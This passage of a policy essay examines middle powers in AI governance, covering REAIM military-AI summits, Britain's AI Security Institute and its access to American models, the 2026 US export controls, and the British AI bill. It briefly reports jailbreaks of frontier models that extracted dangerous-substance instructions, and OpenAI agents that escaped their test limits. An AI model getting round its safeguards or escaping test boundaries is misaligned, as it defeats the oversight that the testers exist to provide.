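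Donald Trump's first administration had resisted the idea, fearing that it would hold back innovation, and joined only weeks before the launch. Canada and France had therefore persuaded the United States to take part, but the body could not oblige it to do anything.

Canada's partnership, GPAI, struggled to stand out from the OECD, which already hosted its secretariat and had published its own AI principles in 2019. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI, which gave it 44 members. The OECD says the partnership's current programme includes data on computing capacity, analysis of AI agents, a policy toolkit for governments and improvements to the questionnaire for Japan's Hiroshima code, which the partnership now helps to run.

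GPAI now has more members and a permanent home, but Canada no longer has a forum that people associate mainly with Canada. France has spread its efforts more widely. It helped found GPAI, hosted the Paris summit in 2025 and held the G7 presidency in 2026. It takes part in nearly every forum, but it is harder to name one service that other countries rely on France for.

### Military AI: the Netherlands and South Korea

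Most agreements on civilian AI leave out military uses, which gave the Netherlands and South Korea an opening. In February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, they held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. South Korea hosted the second and Spain the third.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | Nearly 60 | Yes | Yes |
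| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The third document is not binding, so a state can endorse it without changing anything. REAIM (2026) invites governments, companies and others to review the legality of new AI weapons, test systems for their actual uses, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong. It also recommends that AI support human judgement in war rather than replace it, and suggests that governments set up lines of communication to stop a crisis from escalating.

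The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsing states. Well over half are European, and India is not on the list. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that about 85 states attended, and that delegates told Reuters friction between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything.

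Governments had already dropped the most demanding proposals. An expert commission attached to the process had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, as well as a permanent forum and an expert network. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that none of the three appears in the final text. The nuclear proposal never had much chance. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against.

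The Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored two UN resolutions on military AI. The first passed its committee in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The second passed the General Assembly in December 2025 by 167 to 5, but this time the United States, which has the strongest armed forces of any country, voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

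The second resolution led to a three-day exchange in Geneva in June 2026, which *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first UN gathering on the security implications of military AI. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) notes that the talks have not yet produced specific points of agreement. Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027. Harjani would like it to put less effort into another document and more into working groups that write guidelines, and into a permanent way to involve companies. That seems right, since the Netherlands and South Korea have already produced three texts.

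### South Korea and Britain compared

South Korea's record in civilian AI is the closest to Britain's. It co-hosted the Seoul summit six months after Bletchley and opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, a year after Britain did.

South Korea has a general AI law, the AI Framework Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026. Organisations that use "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care and lending, must manage the risks and explain how they do so. Companies must label AI-generated content. Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations must assess and reduce the risks throughout a model's life. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea.

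The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to change a frontier developer's plans, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. But South Korean officials can also investigate a suspected breach and order a company to correct it, which the AISI cannot do.

Britain has put its effort into expertise instead. The AISI has published far more about individual frontier models than its South Korean counterpart. When an American developer cooperates, Britain learns much more than South Korean law would require the company to disclose. But this access rests on a promise, so if the developer refuses, Britain cannot invoke a legal duty as South Korea can.

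Their industries partly explain these choices. South Korea has its own model developers, including LG and Naver, so a Korean AI law has domestic companies to regulate. It also makes most of the world's memory chips, which makes it somewhat important to the United States regardless of AI diplomacy. Britain has no comparable role in the supply chain, so it had more reason to cultivate developers' goodwill.

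South Korea has also spread its diplomacy more widely than Britain, with one summit on civilian AI and another on military AI in the same year. Britain is better known for assessing what new models can do, and it can share what it learns with other governments. South Korea can tell them how a general AI law works in practice, though only from 2026 onwards. Neither country has yet shown that it can make an American developer act against its wishes.

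### Speaking for developing countries: India

India offers to represent countries that will mostly use AI built elsewhere. Their governments tend to worry more about being unable to afford a frontier model, or finding that it works badly in their languages, than about losing control of one.

India held the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2023 and promoted slogans such as "AI for All". Tran argues that this moved the international discussion away from precaution and security and towards development and inclusion, and that similar language appeared in later negotiations. The change is real, but Tran does not show how much of it India caused. Developing countries have asked for a fairer share of new technology for decades and would probably have done so again without India.

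India made access to AI a main theme of the Delhi summit in February 2026. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the resulting declaration, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The declaration groups its voluntary principles under seven headings, or "chakras". The summit also produced the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools to which the OECD and GPAI are contributing.

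India has powerful rivals for this role. China founded its World AI Cooperation Organisation five months after the Delhi summit. In November 2026 Russia put a resolution to a UN committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The resolution opposed the concentration of AI in a few companies and states and called for wider access for developing countries (CNews, *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ*, 2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

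Russia's narrow win suggests that many governments want the benefits it described but distrust the country offering them. India has an advantage because it works with Washington on technology and with developing countries on almost everything else. But it has not yet turned that position into practical benefits for its supporters, such as guaranteed computing power or a right to test the models they import.

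### Brokerage and the swing states

Brokerage means gaining influence by carrying messages, assurances or standards between rivals that do not trust each other. Tran makes the fullest case that AI creates an opening for it.

Tran starts from the difficulty of seeing how an AI model works. The behaviour of a large model comes from billions of weights acting together, so even someone who has all the weights may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. In one example, models mistook huskies for wolves because the photographs had snow in the background. Methods for explaining a model's output usually produce a plausible story after the event, and two methods can contradict each other. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their models secret.

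If nobody can check a model's reasoning directly, trust has to rest on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. Tran compares this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs after clinical trials even if nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Whoever runs the procedures then gains authority. The United States and China cannot verify each other's claims about AI, and each would be suspicious of the other's inspectors. A technically capable country that can work with both could therefore certify systems, or translate one side's standards into terms the other accepts.

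Tran calls such countries "technological swing states", after the states that decide American elections, and names South Korea, Singapore and India. Some of these cases support the argument much more strongly than others.

South Korea's strategy is to delay and hedge. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but its security depends on the United States. When Washington restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with it. This gave the companies time, but by mid-2025 Washington was threatening to withdraw the waivers. South Korea's diplomacy was skilful, but it acted on its own behalf and did not convey assurances between the United States and China.

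Singapore comes closer to brokerage, because it translates between standards and hosts researchers from both countries. India is instead trying to change what governments talk about. So the three cases mostly show middle powers keeping their options open. Tran does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence or that the three governments were following a deliberate plan.

The opacity that prevents the United States from judging a Chinese model would also hinder a Singaporean inspector. A broker would need access to the best models of both countries, and both would have to trust it to keep their secrets. Even Britain, a close American ally, had trouble getting access to American models in 2026.

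Above all, there is little sign that the US or China wants a broker. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that in November Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to what Tran expects a third party to provide, but neither report mentions one.

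Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). REAIM's documents contain much the same principle, and neither government had endorsed the latest one, from nine months earlier. The Dutch and the South Koreans may have helped make the idea familiar through REAIM, but the United States and China announced their agreement without them.

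China is more open than the United States to talks that include other countries. CNews reports that at the UN Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. But China's support for larger meetings does not mean it would ask Singapore or India to mediate, and it now has its own organisation for holding them.

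The direct talks could still fail. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to disclose. If the two governments cannot agree on these details, they might use definitions and tests that Singapore's researchers have already worked out. So far, though, only scientists and companies have taken up Singapore's offer. Their participation is easier to arrange than that of governments, and it does not commit their governments to anything.

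### Crowded, complementary or mainly on paper

Military AI is now a crowded field. Besides REAIM and the UN exchange in Geneva, there is a convention on conventional weapons, with 128 member countries, under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted those talks to start negotiating rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to continue discussions until 2028, without promising that the result would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement.

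RSIS rejects the idea that the UN track has drawn support away from REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea lead both. The two countries clearly meant the forums to reinforce each other. But a small foreign ministry may have only one or two people who follow military AI, and every new forum takes up more of their time. The competition to speak for developing countries is worse, because India, China and Russia want different things from the same supporters.

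The technical niches fit together better. The Hiroshima questionnaire now links to an OECD catalogue of testing tools, the kind of product Singapore makes, so companies can name the tools they used. The biggest gap in Japan's system is that nobody checks the reports, and Britain's testing could fill it. With the companies' consent, the AISI could tell the OECD which descriptions of safeguards matched its findings. Nobody appears to have arranged this, and companies might write less if they knew someone would check.

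Other niches exist mainly on paper. No government has hired a swing state to certify a rival's models. The Delhi declaration has many endorsers, but its principles create no enforceable duties. The Friends Group keeps adding members, yet nearly half missed its 2026 meeting. If it stopped meeting, Japan and the officials who run its workshops would notice, but many members might not.

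## Credibility: independence from Washington and rules at home

The last of Evans's four conditions is credibility, which depends on a country being independent of larger powers and doing at home what it recommends abroad. Britain has trouble with both, because its testing institute depends on American models and its ministers ask other countries for more than British law requires.

### The refusal in Paris

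Doubts about Britain's independence grew at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including France, India and China, signed a statement promising open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain's objections were vaguer than the American ones, which Vance had made clear in his speech. According to the BBC, a government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street, the prime minister's office, denied following the Americans. It said Britain had acted in its own national interest, and officials pointed to other agreements Britain had signed in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

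These reasons are believable, since the French hosts had given safety less priority than Britain had at Bletchley. But the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain drafted, offered little practical clarity either. Britain also does not appear to have published the changes it wanted, so other governments could not easily tell whether its explanation was true or it was following Washington.

A 2025 opinion piece in The Geopolitics argued instead that Starmer meant to follow Trump in playing down safety, because Britain wanted an economic agreement with the United States centred on AI. The timing fits, but the article has no direct evidence of the government's motives. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal put Britain's reputation on AI safety at risk.

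If the government did hope to please Washington, it gained little that spring. Britain failed to win an exemption from Trump's global tariffs, and American negotiators were pressing it to weaken its digital services tax and online safety rules.

### What Britain needs from American companies

Britain relies on American companies for the leading models, most of the computing power that runs them and much of the money to build more. The Geopolitics notes that Silicon Valley has also financed many AI start-ups around London, Oxford and Cambridge. A trade war or a new export control could therefore affect British hospitals and businesses as well as the AISI.

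The government's answer is to spend £1.6 billion on what it calls sovereign AI, as a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Of this, £500 million goes into British AI firms and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan, which includes up to £400 million for buying new types of chip. The minister said the aim was to control a few technologies that other countries could not do without, which would give Britain something to bargain with, but she did not promise independence. The £1.6 billion is less than 0.5% of what the five biggest American companies expect to invest in 2026.

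Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, said in the same debate that the country could train its own model for millions of pounds. Such a model might be useful in government offices, but it would not be a frontier model, which costs far more. Nor would it help the AISI, which examines models built by others. A paper from the University of Surrey calls building a frontier model in Britain an impossible task. It recommends running other countries' models on local machines, so that nobody abroad can switch them off.

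A country can depend on another and still pass Evans's test, as Australia did while relying on the United States for its defence throughout the Cambodian negotiations. Britain's difficulty is that its ministers propose rules for the same frontier developers they rely on as suppliers. Australia had no such stake in Cambodia.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The American export controls of June 2026 tested the value of Britain's expertise and its friendship with the United States. The order to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, but said the technique had uncovered only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

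Anthropic said that the AISI, the US government and several private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. There is no sign that American officials consulted the AISI before cutting off its access.

Downing Street then asked for an exemption. A source told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than to exempt an ally.

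That is roughly what happened. According to Chatham House, the partial exemption of 26 June covered only American companies and agencies. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. The EU therefore fared much the same as Britain, even though it had signed the Paris statement and Britain had refused to.

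The AISI had access again by late July, because Mythos 5 was one of the models involved in its testing incident that month.

### Whether the AISI kept its access

The institute's position became less certain in September, when Anthropic denied Britain access to Mythos 5.1 and the White House reportedly asked for a first look at other new models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models. Some officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request but had no confirmation.

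According to Mint, a senior American official said the White House made the request "because they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But the AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier, so either the policy was newer than the official suggested or nobody had enforced it consistently.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, expects the trouble to get worse. In TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, he calls any British strategy that relies on the AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models can then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

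McBride's explanation fits the events of June and September better than those of October. That month, the two governments reached an understanding and Narayan said he was "very confident" that the AISI could test the latest generation of models, NDTV Profit reported. The institute has therefore kept much of its access, but it now relies on an arrangement whose terms neither government appears to have published.

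The October arrangement also creates a problem for Britain's reputation. The Telegraph described the access as preferential, and Britain's neighbours know that a country with a privilege they lack has a reason to avoid offending whoever granted it.

### Burnham and Trump on guardrails

Burnham's public statements are the best evidence that Britain can still take positions independent of Washington. In September 2026 he told business leaders in New York that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". The Associated Press reported that Trump also wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

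The White House's request to withhold models was probably not a rebuke, though it looked like one because the news came out in the same week as Burnham's visit. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

Burnham did not back down after access returned. On 30 November he set out the four guardrails he wants in the Manchester Compact, which ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* lists:

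- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Trump has rejected the premise of this list, so Burnham is hardly speaking for him. But Burnham has been careful in how he differs from Trump. He presents the plan as good for innovation and calls Britain one of the "honest brokers" between other nations, and his government did not join the Norwegian and Finnish call for controls on frontier models. A speech does little harm to relations with Washington, and Britain has yet to take a step on AI that an American administration strongly opposed, such as making tests compulsory for American developers.

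Starmer's ministers were more cautious still. When Kendall announced plans in April 2026 to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, she added that this should not be seen as weakening Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

### The British AI bill

Britain's domestic record is weaker than its diplomacy. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which sets out planned laws, the government repeated the aim but listed no bill.

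According to Guardian reports from 2025, ministers first planned a short bill requiring developers to hand over their models to the AISI for testing, and they meant to publish it before Christmas 2024. By February 2025 they had put it off, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, and that bill would take at least another year. The institute still lacks the legal right to test models, which the short bill would have given it.

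Members of the House of Lords were still asking about "the promised AI Bill" on 16 June 2026, four days after the American controls began. One peer said that the AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released Fable anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or stop a launch. The minister neither confirmed nor denied this account of the findings, and replied that sector regulators were best placed to manage the risks.

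That approach makes sense for a bank's use of AI, which a financial regulator can supervise. It works badly for the release of a general-purpose model, because one model can help with cyberattacks, medicine and chemistry, and no single regulator covers all three.

The summer's incidents increased parliamentary pressure on the government. On 4 September the chair of the Commons committee on science and technology wrote to Narayan for an update on AI safety, beginning with the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill the same month, and that Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first.

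The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall mostly on the organisations that attackers target, and they leave AI developers free to decide when a model is safe to release.

There is a reasonable case for Burnham's plan to seek G20 agreement before legislating. A British law written now might clash with whatever the G20 agrees, and developers would prefer one set of rules. But the G20 summit is not until November 2027, and the agreement needs the support of an American president who has mocked the idea. If Britain waits and the G20 fails to agree on principles, Britain will have no bill either. Australia did not wait for other countries on trade. It was already opening its own economy while it pressed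 them to open theirs.

### How British rules compare

Schwab and colleagues give the best measure of where Britain stands. For their August 2026 study of twenty jurisdictions, including Britain, they searched laws, official guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks that could harm a whole sector or society
- evaluating models and checking claims about them
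- prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions' provisions are similar in form but differ in force.

Britain is an extreme case of this. Its 44 provisions, among the most of any jurisdiction, are spread over 16 documents. Only two of these are binding, and each covers a single sector. Britain also accounts for a third of all provisions under which a public authority assesses risks itself, so the British state has taken on much of the work and asks little of developers.

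The gap is widest in evaluation, where six of 136 provisions are in binding law. The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but its detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. Britain has no such duty under either account.

Even the EU's law does not require an outside tester. Of the 136 provisions in the sample, 90 allow or require organisations to assess themselves, and only 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

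The study may underrate Britain a little. It leaves out voluntary company commitments, defence and national security, three areas where Britain has done a lot. It also relies on documents without observing how people act on them, and practice can differ from the text. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Some of its definitions come from EU law, which helps the EU score well.

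With those allowances, Britain practises only part of what it preaches. Burnham wants independent experts to check developers, and the AISI does this more thoroughly than almost anyone. Only two documents in the sample mention testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and one of them describes the AISI's methods. Burnham also wants developers to report incidents quickly, but the only British provision for such reporting by a model's provider is in a non-binding template.

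Britain's credibility therefore depends heavily on whether the Manchester Compact is binding. If it is soft law, as G20 agreements usually are, Britain will be asking other countries to accept roughly what it has at home. If Burnham wants enforceable duties, other governments could fairly ask why Britain has not imposed them on the developers that sell there.

### Whether closeness secures access

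Defenders of the British approach would reply that American developers give the AISI access because Britain is a close ally and makes no legal threats. Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. The minister in the Lords similarly said that the AISI had early access because developers respected it.

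The comparison with Europe gives this view some support. The AISI tested Mythos and Fable before their release. The EU has the strictest AI law in the sample and a far larger market, but its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September 2026, after months of talks. British lobbying also seems to have helped restore access in October.

The evidence is weaker when Washington objects. In June, Britain's close relationship with Washington did not get it an exemption. In September, neither the AISI nor ENISA had access to Mythos 5.1, so Britain's voluntary system and the EU's binding one produced the same result. Britain's access before June may also have depended less on that relationship than on the institute's skilled testers, whose work companies found useful. An independent country with equally good testers might have done as well, but no other middle power has built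 an institute large enough to show this.

A country that keeps its access by pleasing Washington may also have to give way on matters unrelated to AI. After the Mythos 5.1 decision, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its online speech rules. He was speaking only for himself, but American trade negotiators had already raised the same rules.

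A legal duty to submit models would not have solved the problem either. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations, so a law covering models on sale in Britain would not have applied to it. If British law required a US company to submit a model that the US government had ordered it to withhold, the company would very likely obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain.

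A law would help when Washington has no objection but the developer does not want to cooperate. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, had this in mind when he said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". xAI's Grok may have been such a case. Britain is a big enough market that most developers would probably accept a test lasting a few weeks in order to sell there. Some might launch later in Britain than elsewhere, which would disadvantage British users.

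The government can use both friendship and law, because each deals with a different kind of refusal. But neither protects Britain if the US government changes its mind. The University of Surrey paper recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access between governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. A written guarantee would be harder to withdraw than a private understanding, though the US could still break it if it was willing to do so openly. Publishing the guarantee would also let other countries see what Britain had promised in return.

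## What it means for a niche to survive a change of government

Britain's access to American models depends partly on decisions in Washington, but a country can also lose its niche at home, when a new government takes over and has other priorities. It can be hard to tell whether this has happened, because part of a niche may last while the rest disappears. Three tests help to separate the parts:

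- The institution survives if the body, forum or treaty still exists and can still operate.
- The purpose survives if it still does the same job.
- The influence survives if other governments or companies still act on its work.

An office that campaigned for disarmament might keep its staff but spend its time promoting exports. A testing body might keep publishing guidance that nobody follows anymore. Influence can also outlast an institution, as when a commission disbands after its report and governments keep using its ideas.

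None of the tests covers who is in charge. If other countries take over a project and run it well, the work has survived, but the country that started it no longer has a niche.

### Australia after 1996

John Howard's conservative coalition defeated Labor in March 1996 and abandoned both the language of middle powers and much of the activism. According to Evans, Australia "dropped out of the picture" for the next decade while Canada and Norway led the campaigns for treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

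Much of what Labor had built stayed in place. APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that Australia had initiated in 1989, kept meeting, and Howard hosted its leaders in Sydney in 2007. Pearls and Irritations' *The return of great power relations* (2026) describes APEC as an unusual case of major powers joining a body on terms that middle powers had set. By 1996 those powers had their own reasons to attend, so APEC no longer needed enthusiastic support from the Australian government. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement for controlling exports that could help someone make chemical weapons, also continued under Australian chairmanship.

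The Canberra Commission on the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons did worse. Labor had set it up, but it reported in August 1996, five months after the election, and the new government did little to promote its findings. Labor returned to office under Kevin Rudd in 2007 and sponsored a new body with the same purpose, with Evans as one of its two chairs.

Rudd openly called Australia a middle power and used the label to claim a larger role. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*, he succeeded with the G20 but failed with his proposed Asia-Pacific Community and at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit. After the conservatives won again in 2013, Evans says, Australia "largely went back to sleep", except on trade, in relations with individual countries, and at the UN Security Council, where it pressed for humanitarian access to Syria. Australia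 had won its Council seat under Labor for a fixed term that ran to the end of 2014, so the new government inherited it and, to Evans's surprise, used it well.

Evans is a Labor politician judging his opponents, and a count of embassies suggests a different conclusion. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, Goydych compared how Australian governments described the country between 1997 and 2018 with how many diplomatic missions it had. The network grew most after 2013, under a government that avoided the term "middle power" and preferred "top-20 nation". In 2015 that government announced the biggest expansion in forty years. Goydych gives part of the credit to a parliamentary inquiry held under Labor in 2012, so a government's diplomacy may partly reflect its predecessor's plans.

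### Canada after 2006

Canada's reversal concerned the "responsibility to protect" in particular. Under this principle, every state must protect its people from genocide and similar crimes, and other states should act if it fails. The proposal came from an international commission, co-chaired by Evans, that Canada set up in 2000 to consider when outsiders should step in to stop mass killing. Canada led the campaign for the principle, and the UN General Assembly adopted it unanimously in 2005.

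Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office a few months later and had little interest in it. By 2011, according to Evans, the lead had passed to the Netherlands, Belgium, Australia, Rwanda and Ghana, and supporters had formed a "Group of Friends" in New York. Labor's 2007 election win had allowed Australia to help, which partly made up for the loss of Canadian leadership.

The commission's end was no loss because it had finished its work. Canada lost its niche, but the purpose survived because other states took it up. The principle's influence was uneven. The Security Council drew on it when authorising force in Libya in 2011, but Russia and China vetoed resolutions on Syria. Even a more committed Canadian government could hardly have prevented those vetoes.

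Justin Trudeau, a Liberal, won the 2015 election and declared that Canada was back. Robertson and Carr (2023), in *Is anyone a middle power?*, cite several assessments of what followed, most of them critical. Scholars found that mainly the tone had changed, and Jocelyn Coulon, a former adviser to Trudeau, wrote that in practice Liberal foreign policy continued the Conservatives'. By then, five other countries had been leading on the responsibility to protect for years, so Canada could not simply resume its old role.

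Canada's record before Harper was also worse than its reputation. In 1998, under a Liberal government, the scholar Kim Richard Nossal was already complaining of "pinchpenny diplomacy". Efstathopoulos quotes a finding that Canada's talk of being a middle power stayed steady while its policies varied. After 2013, Australia avoided the label but opened embassies. Staff, budgets and what other countries do are therefore better evidence than speeches of whether a niche has survived.

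### Treaties without their sponsors

A treaty depends less on its sponsor's enthusiasm, because each member has accepted its duties. Canada's best-known example is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which governments signed in Ottawa in December 1997. According to *Middlepowerism in the Post-Cold War Era*, Lloyd Axworthy, then foreign minister, pushed for it through coalitions of like-minded states, work with campaign groups and public diplomacy.

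The treaty came into force in 1999 and remained so throughout Harper's nine years in office. Members kept destroying their stockpiles and reporting to one another, with help from a small support office in Geneva. The United States, Russia and China never joined, which was always a serious gap. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty can therefore survive its sponsor's loss of interest and still weaken when its members feel less safe.

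The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Evans's diplomats had helped to complete, took effect in 1997, when Howard was in office. It has its own inspectors in The Hague, so it did not need the Australian government to keep campaigning for it.

The treaty banning nuclear tests does not fit the party explanation well. Evans (2026), in *Australia's middle power diplomacy matters*, credits a conservative Australian government with concluding it. Howard's government practised active middle power diplomacy here, although it disliked the term. After India blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, Howard's ministers took it to the UN General Assembly in September 1996, and the Assembly adopted it.

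Thirty years later the test ban treaty is still not in force, because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But an organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring stations the treaty calls for, and they have detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments use the data even though the treaty does not yet bind them.

Most AI niches rest on soft law, which gives other states fewer reasons to continue the work once the sponsor stops. The responsibility to protect was also soft law, and it lasted only because several governments were willing to take over the campaign.

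### Party, minister or outside conditions

The political scientist John Ravenhill compared the two countries in *Cycles of middle power activism* (1998), asking how well the idea of a middle power explains or predicts their behaviour. His subtitle, "Constraint and Choice", names the main competing explanations, which are the limits that conditions abroad place on a government and the choices that parties and ministers make within them.

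Party alone does not seem to explain the changes of 1996, 2006, 2007 and 2013, although all four followed elections that brought another party to power. Australian conservatives took the test ban to the UN, and Trudeau's victory changed less than he had promised. Carl Ungerer's *The middle power concept in Australian foreign policy* also finds that conservative governments before Howard's saw Australia's place in the world much as Labor did. Robertson and Carr cite Ravenhill's warning that the concept of a middle power would be much less useful if it mainly reflected which party was in office.

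Individual ministers matter. Evans and Axworthy each had a personal programme, and Evans jokes that people accused him of "initiativitis". But the work can continue after a minister leaves. Axworthy left office in 2000, and Canada kept working on the responsibility to protect for five more years under other ministers and a new Liberal prime minister.

The argument that outside conditions shape what middle powers do is that they have been most active when rivalry among great powers was low. Robertson and Carr point to the mid-1940s and the early 1990s. They studied Australia, Canada, South Korea, Indonesia, Turkey and Mexico over about two decades and found that all six became less interested in global affairs and less committed to working through large international bodies. A trend shared by six countries with very different politics is hard to attribute to any one election. *The changing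 architecture of politics in the Asia-Pacific* (2014) argues that middle powers also often choose not to use their influence because of commitments to an ally.

But outside conditions cannot explain why two similar countries behave differently at the same time. Between 1996 and 2006, Australia and Canada faced the same international conditions, yet Canada helped produce the landmines treaty and the responsibility to protect while Australia did much less. By 2013, Australia was doing more than Canada, at least in the Asia-Pacific. *Middle power theory, change and continuity in the Asia-Pacific* (Bezglasnyy, 2013) attributes that difference to ideas and identity, because the two countries had similar material resources.

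The two explanations work best together. International conditions seem to determine when middle powers in general can achieve much, while parties and ministers determine which of them try. Neither explains why APEC continued after the 1996 election while the Canberra Commission's work stalled. That depended more on how far each project had progressed before the election and on who else wanted it.

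### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea, Japan and Canada have each changed leaders since taking on a role in AI governance, but only South Korea has also changed its governing party.

| Country | Change of leader | New governing party? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol to Lee Jae-myung, June 2025 | Yes |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba, October 2024; Ishiba to Sanae Takaichi, October 2025 | No |
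| Canada | Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, March 2025 | No |

#### South Korea

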